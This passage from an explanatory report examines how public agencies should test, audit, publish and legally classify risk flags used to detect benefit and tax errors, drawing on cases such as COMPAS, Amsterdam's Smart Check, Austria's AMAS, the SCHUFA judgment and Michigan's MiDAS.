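An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. The best-known example is COMPAS, a score US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. As *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts, journalists found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, disputed the claim of bias.

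Disputes like this are difficult to settle because there is more than one reasonable way to measure equal treatment. Rearranging the precision formula shows the conflict:

false-positive rate = detection rate × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

In a hypothetical example, 1 per cent of claims are wrong in one group of claimants and 3 per cent in another. Westmere wants a flag to mean the same thing for both groups, so it sets thresholds that give each a detection rate of 80 per cent and a precision of 25 per cent. The false-positive rate is then 2.4 per cent in the first group and 7.4 per cent in the second, so people with correct claims are flagged about three times as often in the second group. If Westmere instead gave both groups a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and kept detection at 80 per cent, precision would be 14 per cent in the first and 33 per cent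 in the second. When base rates differ, no imperfect flag can have the same detection rate, precision and false-positive rate in both groups.

An office therefore has to decide which inequality matters more for the step it plans to take. If a flag leads to a demand for documents or a delayed payment, the false-positive rate matters most, because it measures the share of people with correct claims who bear that burden. The office should also check whether the recorded base rates are accurate. Rotterdam's records, for example, came from uneven investigations, so one group could have looked worse simply because officials had checked it more selectively.

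Some of the difference may also be fixable. The IRS's records on Black and Hispanic fathers have gaps, and filling them could reduce false flags without any trade-off between groups. Gilman reports that studies have found higher rates of wrongful fraud accusations against Black, Brown and other marginalised claimants. An office that publishes only one error rate for its whole caseload will not notice either problem.

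### When no flag is treated as clearance

At Westmere's higher threshold, 99 per cent of unflagged claims are right, only slightly more than the 98 per cent of all claims that are right. The unflagged group still contains 1,000 wrong claims, half of the total. If the office treats unflagged claims as cleared and stops its other checks, those errors can continue for years.

A missed overpayment is bad for public funds and can also harm the claimant. If Westmere overpays someone by £100 a month because of an honest mistake, that person could owe £1,200 if the office finds it after a year and £6,000 after five. A missed underpayment leaves a household short of money for the whole period.

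A missed case of identity theft can harm someone who had no part in it. If a thief's return passes the filters, the IRS posts it, and the real taxpayer is left to deal with the problem. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, more than half a million victims had open cases in 2026, and the wait for a refund or a settled case averaged about 20 months. IRS officials told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration that having to prove one's identity is burdensome, but less so than what these victims go through.

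The argument is reasonably sound if delay is the only harm counted. In 2024 the filters caught about 13 legitimate returns for every confirmed theft. If each of those thefts would otherwise have kept a victim waiting 600 days, the current average for closing such a case, the filters would save time overall as long as they delayed legitimate taxpayers by less than about 46 days each. The IRS posts returns within 13 days on average once people have authenticated themselves. But that figure excludes the time they take to authenticate, and in the 2026 season staff answered only 19 per cent of calls to the telephone line for these cases. The calculation also assumes that every theft would have produced a waiting victim, which probably favours the filters. Even 46 days could be far too long for a family that needs the refund for rent.

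A success rate can easily leave out missed fraud. TIGTA (2025) reported that the IRS had stopped refunds for 99 per cent of the fraudulent returns it identified in the 2025 season. This is a useful measure of what happens after the IRS finds fraud, but it is not a detection rate, because the denominator excludes fraudulent returns that nobody identified. TIGTA also estimated that staff losses could let nearly $360 million in fraudulent refunds through the following year, so stopping fraud depends on staff as well as filters.

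Missed cases can be very expensive. Gilman cites an official estimate that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion from US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 per cent of everything paid out. She attributes most of today's benefit fraud to organised criminals, many of whom use stolen identities. Loss on that scale justifies more checking, but California responded partly by stopping claims in bulk, which put much of the burden of uncertainty on people who were entitled to the money.

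## Testing a flag before and during use

Counting the errors of Westmere's flag required knowing which of the 100,000 claims were wrong. A real office knows this only for the claims it has checked, and an office that trusts its flag will mostly check flagged claims. It can then work out the flag's precision, but not how many wrong claims the flag missed.

### What flagged cases leave out

Suppose Westmere reviews all 6,500 flagged claims and finds that 1,600 are wrong. At least two very different caseloads would produce this result.

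| | Caseload with 2,000 wrong claims | Caseload with 8,000 wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims found wrong | 1,600 of 6,500 | 1,600 of 6,500 |
| Wrong claims without a flag | 400 | 6,400 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong claims expected in a random 1,000 unflagged claims | 4 | 68 |

This is the selective labels problem again. Every wrong claim in Westmere's records has a flag, so the flag appears to have caught them all. A new model trained on those records, with unchecked claims counted as correct, would tend to pass people like the claimant with £30,000 in a foreign bank.

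Missing outcomes can greatly distort the observed rate of bad outcomes. In an example from *Hidden Tails* (2026), 18 per cent of a population always has the bad outcome and the rest never does. Observers see 95 per cent of outcomes in the safe group but only 4 per cent in the risky one, so fewer than 1 per cent of the outcomes they see are bad.

A flag can be precise and still miss many of the cases it is meant to find. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines labels that AI models assigned to job postings. One label was about 95 per cent precise, but an estimate based on it was nearly 40 per cent too low because of the postings the label missed.

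### Random audits and their cost

The remedy is to pick some unflagged claims at random and investigate them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to tell Westmere's two possible caseloads apart, but too small to give a precise detection rate. Finding four wrong claims in the sample would be consistent with about 100 to 950 missed claims in total, or a detection rate between 63 and 94 per cent. If the office audited 4,000 claims and found 17 wrong, the range would narrow to between 72 and 87 per cent. But the larger audit would add more than 60 per cent to the reviewers' work, and nearly all of the 4,000 people investigated would have made correct claims.

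Where German tax offices use risk filters, section 88(5) of the tax code, the *Abgabenordnung*, requires them to select enough cases at random for comprehensive review by officials. Officials must also review the cases that the filter picks out and be able to choose others themselves. The authorities must regularly check whether the system is meeting its aims. The filter's details can stay secret if publishing them would endanger consistent and lawful taxation. The legislation took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. These rules matter because a return that passes the filter can lead to a tax assessment that no official has read.

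A random sample is only useful if staff examine it properly. In *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the audit court of one German state, examined how staff handled randomly selected income tax cases. The state had set its random quota at 3 per cent of cases and later cut it to 2 per cent, the level in other states. The court re-examined 488 randomly selected assessments and found faults in the handling of 60 per cent of them. Staff had checked these cases no more thoroughly than ordinary ones and had made inquiries in only one in five. The working groups that adjust the filters for the whole country relied mainly on randomly selected cases, so some of their evidence was unreliable. The state tax office replied that staff had handled most of the cases before it trained them. The court also wanted written rules, including a requirement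 that reviewers ask for the necessary documents and not accept an entry just because it seems plausible.

When staff audit cases that software could settle alone, they use up some of the time the software saves. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) measures this trade-off on financial data. In Deng's system, software may approve or block a payment by itself only if random audits show that its error rate is low enough, and staff decide the rest. Deng tested several audit rates on online payments, with audit results arriving after three days.

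| Share of payments audited | Share of payments that staff had to review, including audits |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At an audit rate of 5 per cent, there was too little evidence to let the software settle as many payments as at 10 per cent. Above 10 per cent, the audits took more time than they saved. A benefits office should not copy the 10 per cent rate, because Deng simulated the audits and a benefit claim takes longer to judge than a card payment. It should still expect the same kind of trade-off.

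Audit evidence also goes out of date. In one of Deng's worked examples, 6,643 audits had found 85 errors, and the results were about 15 days old on average. Assuming the risk had not changed since the audits, and allowing for chance, the error rate could have been as high as 1.906 per cent. This was just under the 2 per cent limit, so the software could approve low-scoring payments that day. If the risk could have risen by 0.05 percentage points a day, the upper estimate would have been about 2.7 per cent, and staff would have had to review those payments. Deng proves that old results and current scores cannot guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast the risk changes.

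### The tests in order

Testing should start while the flag has no effect on anyone. The office runs the software on live cases without showing staff the flags, stores each flag with its date and software version, and lets staff handle the cases as usual. This tests the flag on records as they arrive, with their gaps and delays, and shows how many flags the office would have to handle each week.

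Next, experienced staff investigate random samples of flagged and unflagged cases without knowing which are which. An investigator who knows that a household has a flag may search its file harder and find more, which would make the flag look better than it is. Somebody else should mix the files and remove the flag and score from each one.

The office can then compare the flag with choosing the same number of cases at random, by a simple rule such as a checklist, or by caseworkers' judgement. If the model finds 30 wrong claims in every 100 and a checklist finds 28, the checklist is probably the better choice, since it is cheaper to run and easier to explain.

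The comparison also has to cover each group separately, and the samples for individual groups may be too small. Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues give an example with 100 food assistance cases, in which the tool flags 8 of the 38 wrong cases among households with children and none of the 12 among households without. Even a difference this large could be due to chance, because a tool that caught 21 per cent of errors in both groups would still miss all 12 about 6 per cent of the time. They warn that a small sample can also fail to reveal a real difference.

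An office must keep testing for misses after launch. In the same example, eight of the tool's 12 flags are correct, so the agency can expect to correct about two-thirds of flagged cases. A fall in that share would be a reason to re-examine the tool, but the share could stay the same while the tool kept missing 42 of the 50 errors. Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the full test when much of the caseload has turned over or when policy or practice has changed. An office should also repeat it after changes to its data or software, or high staff turnover. It must also keep the benefit amount calculated before each review. Otherwise, a case that a reviewer corrected will look as if it had always been right, and a correct flag will count as a false positive.

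### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam carried out much of this sequence with Smart Check, a model that predicted whether a welfare application was "investigation worthy". Normally a caseworker decided whether to pass an application to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

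The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects a score. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Unflagged applications were compared with caseworkers' judgement, so an error that both the model and the caseworker missed would have counted as a success.

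The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports puts this share at 17.7 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent for Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

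The city then reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap in wrongful flags by nationality largely disappeared, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. However, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

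In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and barely changed the chance of finding an application that deserved one. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of the original bias.

The city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot's design makes it hard to settle whether the model was better. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city had no direct comparison, although the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications. The sample was also small.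 If it had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 96 men and 117 women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The real group sizes may have been different, but the reporters' figures and the city's description of its bias analysis as inconclusive could both be right.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The project's staff had wanted about another year of testing. Benefit recipients and advocates on the city's Participation Council had called for an end to the project in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city estimated that the work cost about €535,000.

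Stopping was reasonable on this evidence. But no test could have given the city certainty, and its caseworkers could not have met that standard either. The city returned to a process its own analysis had found biased. It had also published its forecasts more prominently than its results. The Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still states that it can identify applications worth investigating better than a staff member can.

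### Simulating checks on US food assistance

SNAP, the US food assistance programme, already has the random audit that most programmes lack. Every month, states draw a random sample of recipient households, and auditors recheck their files and interview them again. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* uses these records to simulate ways of checking cases before payment. States have a strong reason to be interested, because from October 2027 those with an error rate of 6 per cent or more must pay for part of the benefits.

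The simulation compares three methods. In the first, a risk model trained on records from 2022 and 2023 ranks cases from 2024. Reviewers then search chosen parts of the riskiest files, spending ten minutes on each part, with a 50 per cent chance of correcting the errors there. In the second, an AI tool reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, each of which takes five minutes to check. The third combines the two, starting with the AI flags in the riskiest cases and then moving on to cases without flags.

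Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 per cent, risk scores alone brought 25 below that level, AI flags alone brought 19, and the two combined brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both got a jurisdiction below 6 per cent, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time as the combination.

However, the study simulated its AI flags instead of having an AI system read real case files. It started with errors that auditors had already found, removed some at random and added false ones. The sevenfold saving depends heavily on the study's assumptions about reviewers. It falls to 2.8 times if ordinary searches succeed 80 per cent of the time, and rises to 14 times if they take 20 minutes. The number of jurisdictions that AI flags alone could bring below 6 per cent ranges from 14 to 27, depending on which errors the AI can detect. For example,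 a job that a household never mentioned may leave no trace in the file.

The combined method stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions under every set of assumptions tested, so it is worth testing on real files whose errors independent reviewers have already identified. A pilot would still have to measure what the simulation leaves out, including slower approvals, extra requests for documents and wrongful denials.

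### More evidence for more serious uses

An office that uses a flag only to order its reviewers' queue needs the least evidence. A silent run and a comparison with random order should usually be enough, as long as unflagged cases do not wait much longer than before. If the flag is useless, the main loss is staff time.

Contacting people on the basis of a flag requires more evidence, because claimants with nothing wrong have to find documents and may worry for weeks. The office should have results from blind reviews of flagged and unflagged cases, false-positive rates for the main groups, and evidence that the flag does better than a simple rule. DWP's trial of a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review is an example of this level of use.

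An interim measure needs the strongest evidence, and that evidence must come from the kind of case in which the office would act. Suppose Westmere wanted to be 95 per cent confident that no more than one in 20 payment suspensions would affect a correct claim. It would need to investigate at least 59 randomly chosen cases that met the conditions for suspension and find a real problem in every one. If even one of those claims were correct, Westmere would need a larger test. Its flag, with a precision of 51 per cent even at the higher threshold, would almost certainly fail within the first few cases. In two of Deng's three main datasets, the evidence never justified automatic blocking under a similar limit of 5 per cent, although it often justified automatic approval. Passing the test would show only that the flag was accurate enough. The office would still need legal authority and a reason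 why it could not wait.

### What to publish while the flag is running

An office should publish results for all the cases flagged in a given period and update them until every case is closed. Otherwise slow cases drop out of the figures, as they can with the IRS's identity theft filters. Westmere's table for claims flagged between January and March, as they stood at the end of June, might look like this:

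| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,500 |
| Cleared from the file, without contacting the claimant | 3,100 |
| Cleared after contact | 1,500 |
| Upheld: an officer found the suspected problem | 1,300 |
| Still open | 600 |
| Overturned later, out of those upheld | 90 |
| Median days to close a case | 21 |
| Days within which nine in ten closed cases were settled | 74 |
| Wrong claims found in a random audit of 1,000 unflagged claims | 4 |

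This shows that 22 per cent of closed cases were upheld and that 1,500 people had to answer a letter about a correct claim. Agencies rarely publish this much. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported on a system at the UWV, a Dutch benefits agency, which used visitors' internet addresses to estimate whether claimants were abroad. The system led to 3,600 investigations, of which 460, or about 13 per cent, resulted in amended benefits. Those figures are useful but do not show how many people the system flagged, how long they waited or how many amendments were later reversed.

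Before launch, the office should also set *stop rules*, results that automatically end or limit the use of the flag. For its letters to claimants, Westmere might decide on these:

- If reviewers uphold fewer than 15 per cent of the cases closed in a quarter, the letters stop.
- If more than a tenth of open cases are over 90 days old, the office sends no new letters until staff have cleared the backlog.
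- If an audit of 1,000 unflagged claims finds more than 10 wrong, the office stops treating the absence of a flag as a reason to skip other checks.
- If the banks' data, the savings rule or the software changes, the flag goes back to running silently until it has passed the tests again.

A named official should be responsible for applying these rules, and somebody outside the project should see the figures. Westmere's numbers would not suit every agency. Deng tried to find a common point at which software would hand all decisions back to staff. That point worked in the three main datasets, but in a fourth the software still decided 99 per cent of cases. If an agency borrows its stop rule from another programme, the rule might never take effect.

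### Why few appeals prove little

A low number of appeals or complaints does not show that a system is accurate, though agencies sometimes cite it as evidence. People cannot complain about a flag they never learn of, and those who are underpaid because the flag missed an error may not know about the error either.

People who receive an adverse decision often have reasons not to appeal. They may not understand it, may have missed the deadline, or may find it easier to repay £200 than to spend months arguing. Suppose that 300 of Westmere's 1,300 upheld cases are wrong and one in ten of those claimants appeals. If all 30 win and nobody else appeals, the office can report that only 2.3 per cent of its findings were overturned, although 23 per cent were wrong. The success rate of appeals would be 100 per cent, which would greatly overstate the share of wrong findings because the people who appeal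 are not a random sample.

The office can get a better estimate by choosing upheld cases at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and having an independent officer decide them again from the evidence. If the officer finds that a decision was wrong, the office should correct it and repay the claimant without waiting for an appeal.

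## Judging when a flag has become a decision

Checking a flag against the later decision only makes sense if somebody made that decision. Suppose Westmere gives an officer 200 flagged files a day, each with a drafted letter that ends the claimant's benefit. The officer is allowed to reject any letter, but has little more than two minutes for each file and signs nearly every one. Lawyers disagree about which step counts as the decision in an office like this.

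On the *formal view*, the decision is the final act of an authorised official, here the signature, and everything before it is preparation. One advantage of this view is that the claimant knows what to appeal against and when the time limit starts. Another is that a named person answers for the result. Also, few offices could function if claimants could separately challenge every note, checklist and draft letter used to prepare a case.

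On the *functional view*, the decision is whatever settles the outcome, regardless of who signs. If the officer would have signed almost anything, the flag ended the benefit, and rules that apply only to the signature protect the claimant very little. Under such rules, an office could escape any limit on automated decisions by hiring someone to click a button. The drawback of the functional view is that the same flag could be advice when officers have time to review it but a decision when they are too busy, so nobody can tell from the software alone which rules apply.

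### The SCHUFA judgment

The choice between these views has legal consequences in the European Union. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The leading case on it comes from private credit and concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries that she said were wrong.

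According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96 per cent and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, which is the formal view. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the EU's Court of Justice.

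The CJEU (2023) gave its judgment, in case C-634/21, that December. It identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

- There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so this was easily met.
- The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The court relied here on the German court's finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the score. When a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

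The score was therefore an automated decision, even though a bank made the final decision. If the score counts as the decision, the requirement that it be "solely" automated is much easier to meet, because software alone calculates nearly every score. The bank employee's role now matters only in judging how strongly the bank relies on the score.

The court also feared a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA could refuse to explain it by saying it had decided nothing. The bank could not explain it either, since it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. On the court's reading, Article 22 prohibits such a score unless an exception applies, and the prohibition holds even if nobody invokes it. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to consider whether German law on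 scoring provided a valid exception.

Genicot welcomes the result but points out a practical problem. The same score can be a decision when one bank relies on it entirely, but not when another treats it as one factor among several. Yet SCHUFA must give people some of the required information before it processes their data, and at that point it cannot know how a buyer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and mentions a US law that requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors behind them, regardless of how they are later used.

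The judgment also leaves the threshold for "strongly" open. A score that determines the outcome in almost all cases meets the test, but the court did not have to consider one that does so in 70 per cent of them. The argument about a gap is weaker for a public body that calculates its own scores, since it holds both the score and the claimant's file and can explain both.

### Austria's employment service algorithm

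Austrian courts applied the test to a public body anyway. In 2016 the country's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a system called AMAS. It used each jobseeker's age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties and other data to estimate their chance of being in work for a set number of days within a set period. It then rated their prospects as high, medium or low. The service planned to give most support to the medium group. People in the low group would still have had access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

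Advisers were to start using AMAS on every jobseeker in January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned it from that date unless the service could find a suitable legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines let advisers make the final decision, but it did not consider them binding on the service and thought some advisers might simply adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020 on almost purely formal grounds. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention. If advisers routinely copied the score, that would raise a separate question about how the service controlled its staff.

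Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned this ruling two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It held that the score would be an automated decision if it was decisive in putting people into groups. This would be true even though advisers made the final decision, because the bank had also done so in the SCHUFA case. Guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely on the score *alone*, but the score could still have been *decisive*. The lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave those factors, so it had to rehear the case.

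The facts mattered even more because the employment service's statute gave it sufficient grounds to process the data but did not appear to authorise automated decisions. If the score was decisive, the service would need another legal basis.

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the service, this time on the facts. PPC Land reports that advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their prospects. They were trained to look for things the score left out, such as motivation, debts and housing problems. One obvious weakness was education, which AMAS recorded on a scale with only three levels. Advisers could see an explanation of each classification and ask a colleague in their regional office to check whether it was plausible. They were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score, and the software could not overwrite their corrections.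 The service tracked those corrections so it could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the scores.

Most of these facts concern what advisers could do or were told to do. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation, and experiments on reviewers give some reason to worry about this. The court saw no sign that it would happen here, given the guidelines and controls. That may well be right, but AMAS never became compulsory, so the court had to judge from a pilot and the service's plans. Tracking corrections seems to me the most valuable safeguard on the list, because it could have revealed an adviser who had stopped exercising judgement.

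The ruling came too late to save the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million, and will not revive AMAS. Five years of uncertainty is a real drawback of a test that depends on how people use a score.

A credit case in June 2026 showed how specific the facts must be. A man had asked a credit agency to explain his score. A mail-order company had looked up the score in April 2019, and a poor score could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. A lower court found this possibility enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed, because nobody had established that the company made a particular decision about this man, or how it affected him. By the same reasoning, a benefit claimant would have to show how the flag affected their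 own case, and most of the evidence would be in the office's logs.

Public bodies therefore have good reason to keep such evidence. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2026), wrote to them in January 2026 to warn that Article 22 can apply when AI extensively prepares a decision, even if a person makes the final decision. It recommended that they fully document the influence people actually have on the process.

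### Current rules in the EU and the UK

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision with significant effects only when a contract requires it, legislation authorises it and protects the person, or the person explicitly consents. A benefits office can seldom rely on a contract or consent, so it normally needs legislation. According to the CJEU, that legislation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something legislation may authorise.

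The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The original Article 22 therefore still applied in early December 2026.

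The UK has moved further from a general prohibition. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Solely automated decisions with significant effects are generally lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as the health records that many disability claims contain.

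The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. A model that scores individual claimants therefore could not be exempt, although one that only picks claims for review may fall outside the benefits category. Westmere's hand-written £16,000 rule would probably not count as AI, however harshly the office used it.

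The duties for high-risk benefit systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them through an amendment that the Council adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

*When Is a Decision Automated* argues that legal definitions like these fail to capture systems that assist officials without replacing them. From 2015 to 2020, for example, the British Home Office used a tool to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined applicants at some levels more closely than others. Asking only whether an official made the final decision would miss the tool's effect on how hard an applicant had to work to get a visa.

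### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system could turn a flag into a decision by itself. When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could issue a finding of fraud if the claimant did not reply within ten days. Many of these claimants had stopped claiming and had little reason to check their benefit accounts. Gilman reports that no human took part in the more than 40,000 accusations, and that the notices were worded to make people admit fraud inadvertently.

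MiDAS fails on the formal view as well, because no authorised official made a finding before the state began to collect the money. More than a thousand people declared bankruptcy, and others lost out on homes and jobs because their credit records were damaged.

The 93 per cent error rate that Gilman cites comes from an early audit. When the state completed its review, it reversed about 85 per cent of the roughly 40,000 findings that the software had made alone and about 44 per cent of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had played a part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the two rates does not measure how much they helped. But a 44 per cent error rate shows that involving an employee somewhere in the process was not enough to make the findings reliable.

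Claimants sued, saying the state had taken their tax refunds and wages without proper notice or a chance to be heard. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, about nine years after MiDAS began.

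### A practical test

Four questions help to show whether a flag has become a decision in effect:

1. What happens to the person if nobody acts on the flag?
2. What can the reviewer change?
3. What evidence does the review add?
4. How often does the outcome depart from the flag?

If Nora Pike's file had sat unread for a month, her benefit would have kept arriving. In the version of the story where software stops her payment overnight, she would have had no income until someone read the file. The flag would then have been effectively a decision from the first night, and a later review would be closer to an appeal. The question of what happens while a file sits unread deserves the most weight, because good answers to the other three do not help someone whose file is still waiting.

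A reviewer's power to change the result has to be usable. The officer with 200 letters a day has the authority to refuse but not the time. Other offices let staff accept a flag with one click but require a written explanation and a manager's approval to reject it, which pushes tired people towards accepting. A statement that staff were involved, such as the UK tax authority HMRC's assurance that its Child Benefit suspensions were not automated, doesn't show whether those staff could in practice have changed the result.

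The review should also add information that the flag did not contain. If Westmere's reviewer had only rechecked the £19,400 against the banks' list, a person would have been involved without learning anything new. The letter appointing Pike to manage her brother's money was new evidence about the fact in dispute. For much the same reason, US law on data matching requires independent verification before many adverse actions.

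### Why high agreement proves little

The fourth question is the easiest both to answer with a number and to misread. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 flagged cases and uphold 950 of them.

| | Careful office | Rubber-stamping office |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases with a real problem | 950 | 600 |
| Flagged cases with no problem | 50 | 400 |
| Real problems upheld | 950 | 570 |
| False flags upheld | 0 | 380 |
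| Agreement with the flag | 95% | 95% |

The first office has an accurate flag and reviewers who catch every mistake. In the second, reviewers uphold 95 per cent of cases whether or not there is a problem. The agreement rate is the same because it mixes three quantities:

agreement = (precision × share of real problems upheld) + ((1 − precision) × share of false flags upheld)

The difference between the offices is the share of false flags that reviewers uphold, which is zero in the first and 95 per cent in the second. When reviewers uphold false flags as often as correct ones, their review doesn't distinguish between the two.

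This complicates the SCHUFA test. The finding that banks refused loans in "almost all cases" was good evidence that the score determined the outcome. But conscientious reviewers in a benefits office could agree with an accurate flag just as often. A court would need to look at how the reviewers worked, as the Austrian court eventually did, before concluding that the flag had determined their decisions.

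Low agreement can mislead too. Reviewers who rejected a third of flags at random would agree with the software only 67 per cent of the time, but they would still uphold two-thirds of the false flags.

Random rechecks of upheld cases, which reveal errors nobody appealed, can also help show whether a flag has become a decision, as long as the independent officers doing them do not see the flag or the first result. In a sample of 100, they should find no wrong decisions at the careful office and about 40 at the other. An office can also add old cases that it knows to be correct to the queue with false flags. If it planted 40, rubber-stamping reviewers would uphold about 38 of the flags. The office would have to block any letters or payment changes in these cases so that the test did not harm the claimants.

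## Acting before the facts are known

Even reviewers who catch every false flag need time to do it, and the office has to decide what happens to the claimant in the meantime. Westmere kept paying Nora Pike during the review, but other offices delay or stop payments before the review is finished.

### Interim measures by harm

An office can take several steps before it makes a finding. This table ranks them roughly from mildest to most severe.

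| Measure | Effect on someone whose claim is right | What the office can undo later |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for documents | Hours of work and some worry | Nothing to repay, but the time is gone |
| Compulsory interview | The same, plus travel and perhaps lost wages | The same |
| Delay to a first payment | Weeks of borrowing or going without | It can pay the full sum late, but the debts remain |
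| Suspension of part of a benefit | Cuts to spending, perhaps some arrears | It can repay the missing part |
| Suspension of a whole benefit | Missed rent, bank charges, too little food | It can repay the money, but not restore a lost tenancy |
| Loss of status, such as a work permit or a place on the electoral roll | Loss of a job or a vote | Sometimes nothing, since nobody can vote in a past election |

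The order of severity varies from person to person, and a mild step can turn into a severe one. For example, if a letter gives someone 14 days to send documents and they don't open it in time, their claim closes. HMRC's suspensions of Child Benefit based on travel records belong near the bottom of the table.

Legal remedies can be weakest when a person has no money. In Britain, a claimant whose Universal Credit is suspended has no right of appeal, according to Stevens in *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a guide for welfare advisers. The only legal remedy is judicial review, in which a court considers whether an official acted lawfully. The claimant can appeal only after DWP has made a decision on entitlement, and must first ask DWP to reconsider that decision.

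### When is a hold worth it?

An agency can recover an overpayment from a known claimant by deducting it from later benefits, but it can't do that to a gang using a stolen identity, so some stolen money is never recovered. GAO lists criminal enterprises based in China, Nigeria, Romania and elsewhere among the groups that defraud US public assistance, and calls the North Korean government a significant threat. Against such groups, delaying the first payment by a few days may be the only chance to save the money.

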